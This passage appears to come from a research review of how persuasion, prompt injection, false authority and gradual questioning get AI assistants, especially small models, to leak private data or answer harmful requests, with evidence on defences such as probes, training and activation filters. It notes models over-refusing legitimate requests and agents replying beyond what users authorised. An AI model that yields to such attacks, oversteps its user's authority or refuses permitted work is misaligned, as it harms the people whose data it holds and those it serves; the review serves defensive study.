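Attacks succeeded much more often once the agent could no longer reach anyone to confirm the attacker's story, and He and colleagues conclude that access to such checks is the main defence. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of access, because attackers in the harder tasks also had medical or payment records to draw on and made five to eight requests instead of one to three. In the hardest tasks, accomplices answered the agent's calls, and some agents became more confident in the false story because they had tried to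 check it.

### When pressure alerts the model

He and colleagues repeated the attacks with an added command to ignore the safety rules and act immediately. Such a command gives no reason, so it isn't persuasion, but it shows how models respond to an unsubtle attack. On the Chinese tasks, it raised the success rate for eight of the 11 models. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1% to 68.8%, while the rate for Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%. He and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 recognised the command as an attack and became more guarded.

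Money lost per task fell for nine of the 11 models, even though most of them gave way more often. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the command cutting short the gradual escalation. Agents either refused outright or complied with a small request and then became suspicious. For Qwen3-8B, the average loss fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891 while the success rate rose slightly. These results concern only money, but someone who wants an entire medical record rather than a single detail could face the same trade-off.

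A comparison of attack plans also suggests that gradual approaches work better. Plans written by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set written by a language model. The automated plans often demanded large sums at the start. They also cited facts missing from the user's profile and used obviously fake websites, so abruptness explains only part of the gap.

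Stronger pressure therefore doesn't reliably work better. The direct evidence on private data comes from *PrivDrift*, where pressure reduced leakage in one model and made little difference in two. Newer models detected the ploy when the Wharton group's drug requests included an explicit countdown, which suggests a possible reason. Models seem most likely to detect pressure when it resembles a familiar attack or is unrelated to the task. A deadline that fits the story would be harder to detect. This remains a hypothesis, because no experiment covered here varies how well the pressure fits the story while keeping the secret and the model the same.

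Making models wary of pressure can also lead them to refuse legitimate requests. GPT-5.4 was among the hardest models to deceive in Chinese, but it also refused 45% of legitimate requests from the user's real contacts. Doctors also write urgently in real emergencies, so an assistant that reacts to tone may refuse them while still answering polite questions from someone narrowing down a diagnosis.

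## How small models respond

A clinic can run a small language model on its own server to avoid sending patients' records to an outside company. Many people run one on a laptop or phone for the same reason. But a stranger who can write to the model can still try to talk it into disclosing private information.

Running a model locally can also remove some protection. A company that hosts a model can screen requests and answers with separate filters and trace repeated attacks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* that phones and similar devices often lack the computing power for strong filters, and that misuse of an offline model is hard to trace. Protection therefore depends more on the model's own resistance to attacks.

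Researchers use different size limits for "small" models. Wang and colleagues set the limit at 5 billion parameters, while Zheng and colleagues focus on models with 1 to 30 billion, which they describe as the ones people most often run themselves.

### Five policies and five attacks

POLAR-Bench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, has 7,852 test cases in ten domains, including medicine, recruitment, finance and housing. In each case, a user's model reads a private document and talks to an outside party's model. A typical document contains about six protected details and four that the task requires. Zheng and colleagues tested 22 models as the user's model.

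Every case has a written privacy policy of one of five types. The policy may:

- list the protected fields, such as phone number and address
- name a category, such as contact information
- allow disclosure on a condition, such as a request from a clinician
- allow only a less precise version, such as the country but not the city
- conflict with the task, for example by protecting the detail that decides which candidate is best

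The type of policy made little difference. On average, the models withheld 78.7% to 82.6% of the protected details, depending on the policy type. The type of attack mattered much more, as the table shows.

| Attack | What the outside model does | Protected details withheld | Task details shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks for everything in one message | 89.7% | 75.6% |
| Prompt injection | Claims that a system, debugging or audit order overrides the policy | 87.3% | 75.5% |
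| Role confusion | Speaks as an auditor, clinician or other trusted person | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| Gradual questioning | Moves from harmless to protected details over three to six messages | 78.1% | 84.2% |
| Yes/no narrowing | Asks up to ten yes/no or multiple-choice questions | 66.1% | 76.9% |

Role confusion is the benchmark's test of false authority. The attacker may not claim that the policy has been lifted, so the attack works only if the attacker's role seems to justify access to the information. The models withheld 6.8 points less than under a direct request, but this difference doesn't isolate the effect of the false role. The direct request isn't a neutral baseline, because it also cites the needs of the task. It is also a single message, whereas an attacker in a trusted role can send several. The models shared 6.4 points more of the task details under role confusion too, so they may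 have said more because the conversations were longer.

Policies with conditions had the highest average privacy, and Zheng and colleagues found no significant interaction between policy type and attack type. These results are only mildly reassuring, because a policy that lets clinicians have a detail still seems vulnerable to attackers who pose as clinicians. The averages don't separate those attacks from ones where the claimed role doesn't meet the condition, such as when the attacker poses as an auditor.

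The averages also obscure large differences between models. GPT-5.4 withheld nearly everything under every attack. Ministral-3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, withheld 69.4% under direct requests, 41.8% under gradual questioning and 33.2% under yes/no narrowing. Its average over all five attacks was 48.3%, so it must have averaged about 48.5% over the other two, role confusion and prompt injection. Those two attacks lowered its rate by about 21 points compared with direct requests, but lowered the average model's rate by less than 5.

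A leak during an attack doesn't prove that the attack persuaded the model. In one medical conversation that Zheng and colleagues publish, the outside model orders the assistant to override its privacy settings. The assistant refuses and repeats that it must follow the policy. It then suggests contacting the patient directly and supplies the patient's e-mail address and phone number. By the end it has disclosed all six protected details. It rejected the order but didn't apply the policy to its own suggestions.

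The benchmark's string matching also misses some leaks. In a conversation about a billing dispute, the assistant reveals that the customer pays with an American Express card, lives in Switzerland and has contacted support several times that month. The policy protected the card brand with its last four digits, the full address and the exact number of contacts. The partial details didn't match these strings, so the assistant received a perfect privacy score. Leakage could therefore be higher than measured, especially under yes/no narrowing, where a bare "yes" can be a leak.

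### Size and training

Zheng and colleagues report that models with 1 to 30 billion parameters withheld fewer protected details, on average, than frontier models. The ten models in this range withheld an average of 72.4%, and the eight with 31 to 120 billion parameters averaged 82.0%. GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each withheld over 99%.

Smaller and medium-sized models overlap a great deal in how well they protect private details. The smaller models kept between 46.3% and 98.9% of the protected details private, and the medium-sized ones between 56.2% and 99.7%. The only two models that leaked more than half of the details both had 3 billion parameters. Google labels its smallest Gemma 4 models by "effective" parameters, a count that leaves some parameters out.

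| Model | Parameters | Protected details withheld | Task details shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 46.3% | 78.1% |
| Ministral 3 | 3 billion | 48.3% | 82.3% |
| Ministral 3 | 8 billion | 68.0% | 84.3% |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 59.0% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 2 billion effective | 73.0% | 87.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 4 billion effective | 95.3% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 99.7% | 83.2% |
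| Apertus | 8 billion | 65.7% | 71.2% |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 57.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 88.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 87.8% | 61.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 billion | 98.9% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 98.2% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 70 billion | 56.2% | 84.6% |

As model size increased, privacy improved in the Gemma 4 family, fell in Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, and rose and then fell in Ministral 3. The Gemma 4 model with 4 billion effective parameters withheld far more private information than the Apertus model with 70 billion parameters.

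A few of the paper's figures are inconsistent, though the discrepancies don't change the overall pattern. The text gives 62.0% for the smallest Ministral model, while the tables give 48.3%. One table lists Qwen3-32B at 53.4% and SmolLM3 at 39.9%, while others list them at 77.3% and 46.3%. The higher figures for these two models are probably right, since they fit the averages across all models.

The last two rows of the table are the strongest evidence that training matters as well as size. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter model by training Llama 3.3 further on answers from a larger reasoning model, a process called distillation. The new model was the same size and better at science questions, but it withheld only 56.2% of protected details, compared with 98.2% for Llama 3.3. The further training seems to have removed much of the model's ability or inclination to follow a privacy policy.

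Zheng and colleagues also compared privacy with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions often used to measure reasoning. Across the 20 models with published scores, the correlation was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.90), so differences in the science score account statistically for a little over half of the variation in privacy. The correlation between the science score and the share of task details was slightly negative and could easily be zero.

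Better reasoning may help a model recognise what it should withhold. But developers who build models that reason well may also invest more in safety training, which would produce the same correlation. Better reasoning does not always come with better privacy, since the distilled Llama model's science score rose from 50.5 to 65.2 while its privacy score fell sharply. The correlation excludes both Apertus models because Zheng and colleagues had no science scores for them.

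All these figures come from English test cases with invented people, and Llama 3.3 wrote every attack. When Zheng and colleagues tried other models as the outside party, the larger Apertus model's privacy score varied by 3.9 points and Llama's by 0.1. A more skilful attacker might widen or narrow the gap between small and large models.

### Persuading small models to answer harmful questions

Evidence on much smaller models comes from tests of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions from 14 categories and 12 attacks, including Zeng and colleagues' method of rewriting a request persuasively. For 61% of the models, the average success rate across the attacks exceeded 40%. Without any attack, 22 of the 59 models answered over half of the questions.

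Persuasion raised the success rate for all 16 well-guarded models, which answered fewer than 20% of the plain requests, and lowered it for all 22 poorly guarded models, which answered more than half. The table gives examples, including two larger models that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Plain request | With persuasion | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 12.9% | 15.1% | +2.2 points |
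| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 14.3% | 45.1% | +30.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 27.1% | 44.0% | +16.9 points |
| MobiLlama | 0.5 billion | 52.9% | 18.0% | −34.9 points |
| TinyLlama (version 1.0) | 1.1 billion | 71.4% | 47.7% | −23.7 points |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 50.3% | −25.4 points |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 12 billion | 18.6% | 42.6% | +24.0 points |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 33.7% | +13.7 points |

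The two StableLM models differ by 57 points on plain requests but by only 8 with persuasion. Testing only plain requests would make the larger model look far safer, and reporting only the uplift from persuasion would make the smaller one look immune to it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that weak models lose track of elaborate requests. They used another language model to rate how relevant each answer was to the attacker's goal. The model families that best resisted complex attacks, relative to plain requests, also gave the least relevant answers. In the MobiLlama family, fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded when the attacker began with harmless conversation and steered it towards the harmful question. These models had readily answered plain harmful questions, so they probably didn't follow the conversation, rather than noticing the danger and refusing.

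Rewriting the requests to be persuasive may also have weakened them. A persuasive version can be longer and less explicit than the plain one, so a model might answer it fully without producing anything harmful.

Model size had almost no correlation with the attacks' average success rate (0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1), but that average combines opposing patterns. Models with better general knowledge were much less likely to answer plain harmful questions (a correlation of −0.71) and more likely to comply with the attack that builds up gradually (0.54). Larger models were more vulnerable to AutoDAN, the automated method that produces readable attacks (0.44). Within the SmolLM2 family, AutoDAN succeeded 34.3% of the time against the 360-million-parameter model and 61.4% of the time against the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

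Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about size in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, which compared 13 models of up to about 4 billion parameters with three of 7 or 8 billion. Larger models were slightly safer against plain harmful questions, and their advantage grew under jailbreaks. The five attacks used nonsense strings, words drawn in text characters, nested fictional scenes, AutoDAN and translation into less common languages, and none relied mainly on persuasion.

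The disagreement may come from the choice of models and attacks. Yi and colleagues tested only 16 models but included larger ones, while Wang and colleagues based their correlation on 59 models, all below 5 billion parameters. Size could matter little below 5 billion parameters and still matter between 1 and 8 billion, or between 5 billion and a frontier model. Both studies show that models of similar size can differ enormously. For example, Yi and colleagues found that TinyLlama answered far more plain harmful questions than Llama and MiniCPM models with about 1 billion parameters.

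Training again explains some of these differences. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM, one of which had been trained further using data about which answers people prefer. That version answered 45.7% of plain harmful questions, compared with 18.6% for the other. They suspect that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few examples of refusal.

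People who run models at home often use compressed versions, which store each parameter less precisely to save memory. Compression doesn't seem to make models easier to jailbreak. In tests on the Qwen2.5 family, it slightly reduced the success of attacks, although these tests didn't cover private data.

The results for harmful requests may not carry over to a clinic's records. Small models often answered harmful questions with vague or repetitive text, and Wang and colleagues conclude that this limits the practical danger. A model can leak a diagnosis, though, just by copying a word from the record it was given. The 14 categories include violations of privacy, where success rates were moderate, but this category has only five questions, and the main text doesn't report persuasion results for it separately.

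### When more capable models leak more

The highest leakage from a leading model occurred in a different type of test, *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025). An AI assistant had access to an invented user's e-mails, calendar, medical history and financial records. It had to plan a trip, buy insurance or find a home by talking to an outside company's agent, which had real options to offer but also tried to obtain private details. The test included 611 such attempts across 12 users.

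The agent gave reasons for its requests that fitted the task. In one conversation, it recommended places for climbing and diving, then asked for the user's medical insurance number, which it said the activity providers needed for prior approval. In others, it asked for the names of family members or a doctor, citing rules that didn't exist. Gomaa and colleagues examined seven conversations closely, five of them about private details. The assistant didn't question the supposed requirement in any of those five. Their setup gave assistants no trusted source for checking such claims, but an assistant could have asked for proof or declined.

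The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the assistant passed on any of the private text they had marked beforehand. The table also shows how much of the travel plan each assistant completed. Gomaa and colleagues report results across all three tasks for four of the seven models.

| Model | Successful attempts, travel | Travel plan completed | Successful attempts, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
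| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 83.1% | 37.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 65.3% | not reported |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 75.5% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 95.2% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 90.5% | not reported |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 99.1% | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 96.6% | 84.7% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that larger models leak more, but the models' developers don't publish parameter counts, so the results concern capability rather than size. All seven models tested are commercial models from 2025 or earlier, and none is the kind of small open model that a clinic would run itself. The two Gemini 2.5 models make the fairest comparison because they belong to the same generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked more than twice as often as Flash and completed somewhat more of the plan.

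Leakage depended heavily on how relevant the information was to the task. When Claude Sonnet 4 arranged insurance, attempts to get useful information in more detail than necessary succeeded 94.1% of the time. The rate was 83.2% for related details that the company didn't need and 57.7% for unrelated ones. Attempts to get health information succeeded 96.2% of the time when the task was insurance and 50.0% when it was finding a home. The assistant seems to have used relevance as a rough test of whether it could share something, which works badly against an attacker who can make almost any detail sound relevant.

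How vulnerable the more capable models were depended on the attack. Gomaa and colleagues also had the outside agent try to make assistants take unwanted actions, such as cancelling insurance, or accept options the user didn't want. These attacks succeeded 60.4% of the time with GPT-5 but only 10.7% with Claude Sonnet 4, even though Sonnet 4 gave away private details in most privacy attacks.

### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

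GPT-5.4 leaked about 0.14% of protected details in one benchmark, while GPT-5 gave away private details in 84.7% of attempts in the other. The first figure counts details and the second counts attempts, but that difference is not enough to explain the gap. Even if each attempt had targeted six details and counted as successful when any one leaked, GPT-5.4's leak rate would produce success in only about 0.8% of attempts.

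The most obvious difference is that POLAR-Bench gives the model a written policy on what to protect. Gomaa and colleagues describe no such instructions, so their assistants had to infer from the setting what an insurer or travel agent should know. Strong models may judge unstated norms badly even if they follow stated rules almost perfectly.

The comparison can't prove this, because the models, conversations and scoring also differ. For example, if an assistant only needs to confirm that the user owns climbing gear, Gomaa and colleagues count it as a leak to report where and when the user bought it. Rerunning their test with a written policy would show how much the policy contributes.

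A policy helps only if the model follows it. Ministral-3-3B and SmolLM3 had a policy in every case and still gave away more than half of the protected details. In Zhang and Yang's simulation, detailed instructions for verifying identity helped some of the weaker models little or not at all. A clinic that uses a small model therefore can't assume that a more detailed policy will make the model safe.

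A model's ability to understand the attack also matters, but probably less for privacy than for elaborate jailbreaks. The smallest models in the study by Wang and colleagues often failed to follow complex requests. But a stranger can claim to be an auditor in one short sentence, and the results for Ministral-3-3B suggest that a 3-billion-parameter model understands such requests well enough to be vulnerable to them. Much smaller models may be protected by their failure to understand, but this would also make them poor assistants.

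Helpfulness could explain why the more capable models leaked more to the travel agent, since completing a plan requires sharing information. Across the seven models, the correlation between leakage and the share of the plan completed is about 0.72, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.96, so the link is uncertain. In POLAR-Bench, the correlation between privacy and the share of task details provided is about −0.19 across 22 models, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. Models can therefore be helpful without leaking, at least when they have a written policy.

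Some models that appear private are just doing less of the task. GLM-4.7-Flash withheld 98.9% of protected details but shared only 61.2% of the details the task required, and GPT-OSS-20B shared barely half. Claude Haiku 3.5 leaked the second-least in the travel test but left about a third of the plan unfinished. Assistants that stop early may also face fewer requests for private details, because the outside agent typically waited until the second or third exchange to ask.

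In POLAR-Bench, only five of the 22 models withheld more than 95% of protected details and shared more than 80% of task details. One was the Gemma 4 model with 4 billion effective parameters, so a small model can do well on both measures. The other four were GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. A clinic would learn more from testing the model it plans to use than from looking at the model's parameter count.

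None of these studies varies the type of persuasion, the size of the model and the protection of private data together. Zheng and colleagues come closest, but they include only one attack based on a claimed role, with no matched neutral version, and don't test flattery, urgency or false consent. A suitable experiment would compare several sizes of one model family, all trained the same way, and include matched neutral requests and legitimate ones.

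Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose about 30% of conversations leak. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in uplift between two sizes, researchers would need this many conversations in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 660

Three model sizes, seven types of persuasion and two versions of each request make 42 groups, or about 27,700 conversations, not counting the legitimate requests. The Wharton group's second study used 126,000 conversations.

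## Why models give way and what stops it

When a clinic's AI assistant gives a patient's test result to a stranger, it may not understand the privacy norm it is breaking, or it may represent the norm correctly and break it anyway. In the first case the model has to learn the norm, and in the second something has to make it act on the norm when it answers.

### Recognising a norm without acting on it

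*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally* looks for the second kind of failure in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers used an activation probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states. They wrote 500 pairs of short descriptions. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression either with a consulting specialist or with friends at a dinner party. Each description came with a request to judge whether the practice was acceptable. Just before the model would have answered, the researchers recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers *h*, and fitted a formula to predict the right verdict:

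probability that the flow is acceptable = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A model computes in stages called layers, each with its own state. At the best layer, the probe separated acceptable from unacceptable flows perfectly in all four models. On ConfAIde, an existing privacy benchmark, a probe trained only on these pairs scored up to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

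The models behaved much worse than these scores suggest. In 200 role-plays, Llama-3.1-8B played someone who knew a secret, such as a colleague's eating disorder, and was asked about it. It disclosed the secret in 85 of them (42.5%). Sharing was the right choice in half of the scenarios, so if the LLM judge counted only wrongful disclosures, the model leaked in 85 of the 100 cases where it should have kept the secret. But the paper prints only one version of the judge's instructions, which treats any disclosure as wrong, so some of the 85 may have been correct. The same model leaked in 24.1% of 270 ConfAIde scenarios about confidences, which is probably a less ambiguous result.

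The probe cannot show that a model represented the norm when it leaked information. The researchers probed the models on prompts that asked for a verdict, but counted leaks in role-plays that did not ask for one. A model's internal state just before a verdict also largely determines that verdict, so the probe may show only that the models can classify a disclosure when asked.

None of the role-plays contained a persuasion attack either. To explain persuasion, researchers would have to read the probe before and after the stranger's false claim. If the reading stayed at "unacceptable" while the assistant disclosed the result, the assistant would have failed to act on the norm. If the reading changed, the claim would have altered how the assistant represented the situation.

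The researchers also tried to close the gap by steering, which means changing the internal states while the model writes. They looked for a direction in the states that corresponded to each of three parameters: information type, recipient and transmission principle. They then added all three directions at once:

steered state = *h* + α × (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃)

Here α sets the strength, and at α = 1 disclosure in the role-plays almost vanished. The paper gives the remaining rate as 5.0% in one place and 0.5% in another, and the relative improvement it reports is consistent with 0.5%. On ConfAIde, leakage fell from 24.1% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 23.7% to 43.3% for the older Llama-2.

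Steering also wrecked ordinary answers, so the clinic could not use the method in this form. On 200 instructions unrelated to privacy, Llama-3.1-8B's average helpfulness score fell from 4.58 out of 5 to 1.04 at half strength and to 1.00, the lowest possible score, at full strength. A model that writes nonsense leaks little, so the fall in leakage does not prove that the three directions carry the privacy norm.

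### How training and setting weaken the norm

A clinic that wants a warmer assistant might train its model further on sympathetic conversations. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that such fine-tuning can damage a model's handling of privacy even when the training data contains no privacy violations.

They fine-tuned two small OpenAI models on 3,000 examples from each of several datasets, then measured the damage with PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 scenarios in which a model chooses between options for handling someone's details. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, so a 24.3% fall from 90% would leave about 68%.

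| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic dialogue | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| Empathetic dialogue with irrelevant demographic details added | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints internal variables for debugging | −20.2% | −18.8% |

School mathematics problems caused no measurable loss, so fine-tuning as such is not to blame.

The largest drops in accuracy came from training data that Goel and colleagues wrote to reward helpfulness. They paired each of 3,000 office tasks with two equally useful answers, one in which the assistant decided for itself which e-mails and files to use and one in which it asked the user first. Training on the first kind cut accuracy by 70.2% on average across the models, while training on the second cut it by less than 1.5%. The models seem to have learned that they may use any information they can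 access. That would also explain the effect of the debugging code, though Goel and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis.

The clinic could easily miss the damage. After training on empathetic or customer support data, the models' scores on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2%, and their general knowledge held steady or improved. The clinic would have to run its own privacy test after each round of training.

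Goel and colleagues also examined the layers of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. In the original model, the late layers came to favour the option that protected privacy. After the helpfulness training, they favoured the one that leaked information, and in the final layer the direction separating the two options had roughly reversed. Because the final layer is so close to the output, this reversal may partly reflect the change in behaviour. Still, it suggests a different fault from the one in the probe study, because here training altered the internal signal.

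Placing up to 256 examples of over-eager assistance in the prompt, without any training, had no significant effect, so an attacker probably can't cause this kind of collapse by filling a conversation with them. A collapsed model seems likely to give way more easily to persuasion too, but nobody has tested this.

Whether a model leaks personal data can also depend on who it is told will receive the data. *The Interlocutor Effect* compares requests in which one sentence described the recipient as a person or an AI agent, while the privacy policy and the stored data stayed the same. The models answered in ordinary text or in JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data. The table gives the share of answers that leaked personal data.

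| Model | Person, text | AI agent, text | Person, JSON | AI agent, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 68.0% | 91.0% | 69.4% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 95.5% | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.2% | 96.4% | 80.2% | 90.5% |
| Mistral Large | 94.0% | 96.5% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| All models | 83.3% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 83.1% |

The rates are high because the scenarios were adversarial. A test with ordinary requests produced 12% leakage. The AI label added 11.5 points on average in text and almost nothing in JSON. The largest increase, 23 points, was for Llama 3.3, but a follow-up experiment on that model found no significant effect, so the figure does not reliably predict what would happen elsewhere.

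In the additional test, GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to the AI agent. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, so a technical setting may make a model leak more whether the recipient is a person or a machine. This matters to the clinic because a stranger can claim her request comes from a hospital's scheduling software. In the health care scenarios, labeling the recipient as an AI agent raised leakage in text from 59% to 83%.

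The researchers suggest that certain attention heads, components that control which earlier words a model draws on, restrain disclosure to people and are less active when the recipient is an AI agent. In a pilot on Llama-3.1-8B, switching off one such head made the model leak a Social Security number. Copying activity from the case with a human recipient into the case with an AI agent restored the protection. Llama-3.1-8B was not among the four models in the main test, and the researchers present the idea as a hypothesis for others to test.

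### Written instructions

An operator who finds that a model leaks private information will usually write a stricter policy first. This takes little effort and can be done with any model, but its effect depends on how the model interprets the text. The leading models in POLAR-Bench followed their policies almost perfectly, but some small ones did not, and the planning attacker in the audit by Das and colleagues often got past even strict instructions.

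Short reminders can greatly reduce the success of some attacks on small models. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, using general harmful requests rather than private data. One defence adds a reminder to answer responsibly, and another tells the model to put safety before helpfulness. The table gives attack success rates for five of the nine attack methods.

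| Attack | No defence | Reminder | Safety before helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (automated search for readable text) | 100% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| PAIR (a second model keeps revising the request) | 18.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| TAP (a branching version of the same idea) | 58.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 46.5% | 0% | 0% |
| CodeChameleon (request disguised as code) | 61.0% | 25.5% | 0% |

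The first column comes from a separate test with a different LLM judge, so the size of each improvement is approximate. The attacks were also not designed to get around the defence, and an attacker who knew about the reminder could adapt. Mia and colleagues do not report how many harmless requests the model refused because of the instructions, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better telling harmful requests from harmless ones and how much from refusing more requests overall.

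Instructions help more when they specify a check the assistant can carry out. A general reminder to protect patients would not cover how the clinic's assistant should respond to someone who says she is the treating doctor. Zhang and Yang's identity procedure includes such a check, but weaker models followed it unreliably.

### Training

Training can make a model resistant without requiring extra text or computing power when the model is in use, but it is difficult to teach the model the right distinction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) whose developers had trained it to resist commands planted in outside material. They gave it the e-mails described earlier, in which one clause either claimed that an assistant had authority to reply or made a neutral request.

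When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have replied to any e-mails. The original Llama still replied to 49.8% of the neutral e-mails and 54.0% of those that claimed authority. SecAlign replied to 85.1% and 88.2%. Claiming authority raised the reply rate by only 3 to 4 percentage points in each model, so most of the failures had little to do with it. Some of the neutral e-mails said that an automated reply would be fine, so the comparison may understate the effect of claiming authority.

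Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught SecAlign to ignore the typical wording of planted commands without teaching it what the user had authorised. SecAlign still did legitimate work, sending over 99% of the replies the user had asked for. But the training also made it less likely to report planted commands. When asked to report suspicious content in a separate set of e-mails, SecAlign flagged 54.6% of the planted commands, while the original model flagged 89.8%.

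Training aimed directly at privacy has also transferred poorly. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally* trained small additional sets of weights to push Llama-3.1-8B's states towards the privacy direction that the probe had found. Disclosure in the role-plays fell from 42.5% to 16.0%, and the judge rated 84% of the answers appropriate. But on ConfAIde, leakage rose from 24.1% to 31.9%.

Choosing training data carefully can at least limit new damage. Goel and colleagues scored each empathetic conversation by how far it pushed the model's states away from the direction that protects privacy, then removed the worst 10%. The loss on PrivacyLens shrank from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. The worst examples tended to be long, personal exchanges in which the assistant affirmed or mirrored the user's feelings. Mixing the helpfulness data with an equal amount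 of cautious data still left GPT-4o-mini with a 65% loss, down from 98.1%.

Small models are cheap to train, so a clinic could train one on its own examples, built from conversations with strangers, patients and doctors. The assistant could learn to withhold results from people who claim no role and to notice when a series of questions would together reveal a diagnosis, but it could not learn to tell a doctor from an impostor who sends the same message.

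### Activation filters

An activation filter uses a probe to read the model's internal state after a message arrives, and blocks the answer if that state resembles those that attacks produce. The filter, rather than the model, then determines whether the request is refused, but its result still depends on how the model represents the message.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, built such a filter for private data. They trained it on examples of permitted and forbidden requests, using the same kind of formula as the probe study. For long conversations, they measured how the state moved with each new message, scored each movement with a second set of weights *w*, and added up the scores. The intermediate states cancel out in the sum:

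drift after *t* messages = *w* · (*h*ₜ − *h*₀)

The alarm depends on how far the conversation has moved the model from its starting state *h*₀ in the direction associated with attacks. A series of harmless-looking questions can therefore trigger it even if no single question would.

They tested the filter on the scenario in which a hospital's agent helps an insurer with a claim. With Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters), the filter detected every attack within a few messages. Llama Guard 4, a general safety filter from Meta, missed 65% of the attacks and flagged every legitimate conversation. It had received the privacy policy, but it was trained to detect general harm.

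The results for NeuroFilter are promising but rest on few conversations. The test set held at most 40 attacks, and even detecting 40 out of 40 is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 9%. The paper reports a false alarm rate of 0.05%, but so few conversations could hardly produce a rate that low, so the intended figure may be 5%. In the test of single messages, the filter made no errors on a model with 7 billion parameters. But each message appeared with many patient profiles, and the split between training and test data only kept identical pairs of message and profile from appearing in both. The training data may therefore have included the same messages as the test data.

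False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 legitimate conversations and five attacks a day. A filter that catches every attack but flags 5% of legitimate conversations would stop 55 conversations, 50 of them legitimate. The clinic could send flagged conversations to staff instead of refusing them.

Das and Fioretto ran three other automated methods against the filter to see whether it recognised unfamiliar attackers. With the alarm threshold tuned on the original attacks, one model's filter needed up to seven messages to catch all the new ones. With a lower threshold, it caught all the attacks by two of the methods within five messages, but raised one additional persistent false alarm. A delay of several messages could be too long, because one attacker in the earlier audit was most likely to obtain a leak near the start.

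A filter trained for one setting may be useless in another. The direction associated with attacks in the insurance scenario was almost unrelated to the one in the interview-scheduling scenario, and a filter trained on general jailbreaks was never more than 65% accurate on the insurance messages. The clinic would have to write its own examples and retrain the filter whenever it fine-tuned the model.

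The method otherwise suits a small model on a local server. The filter for the 32-billion-parameter model used about 40 kilobytes of memory and added less than a tenth of a millisecond per message. The method also worked on compressed models. It requires access to the model's internal states, which a clinic has when it runs an open model itself but usually lacks when it rents one from a provider.

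Mia and colleagues propose GUARD-SLM, a filter for small models that works in a similar way on single messages. On Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, it cut the success rate of eight of nine attack methods to zero and that of the other to 0.74%. All the attacks sought harmful content. Mia and colleagues included 200 harmless instructions in their evaluation data but do not report a rate of wrongful refusals.

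Their results by layer suggest that the filter partly recognises the format of known attacks. At the first layer, it caught only about half of the plain harmful requests but every example of eight of the nine attack methods, even though disguising a request does not make it more harmful. The filter's training data apparently included all nine methods. A polite false claim in ordinary prose looks more like a plain request. Filters at later layers caught 99.5% of the plain harmful requests on Llama-2 but only 88.5% to 93.5% on Vicuna, a model of the same size.

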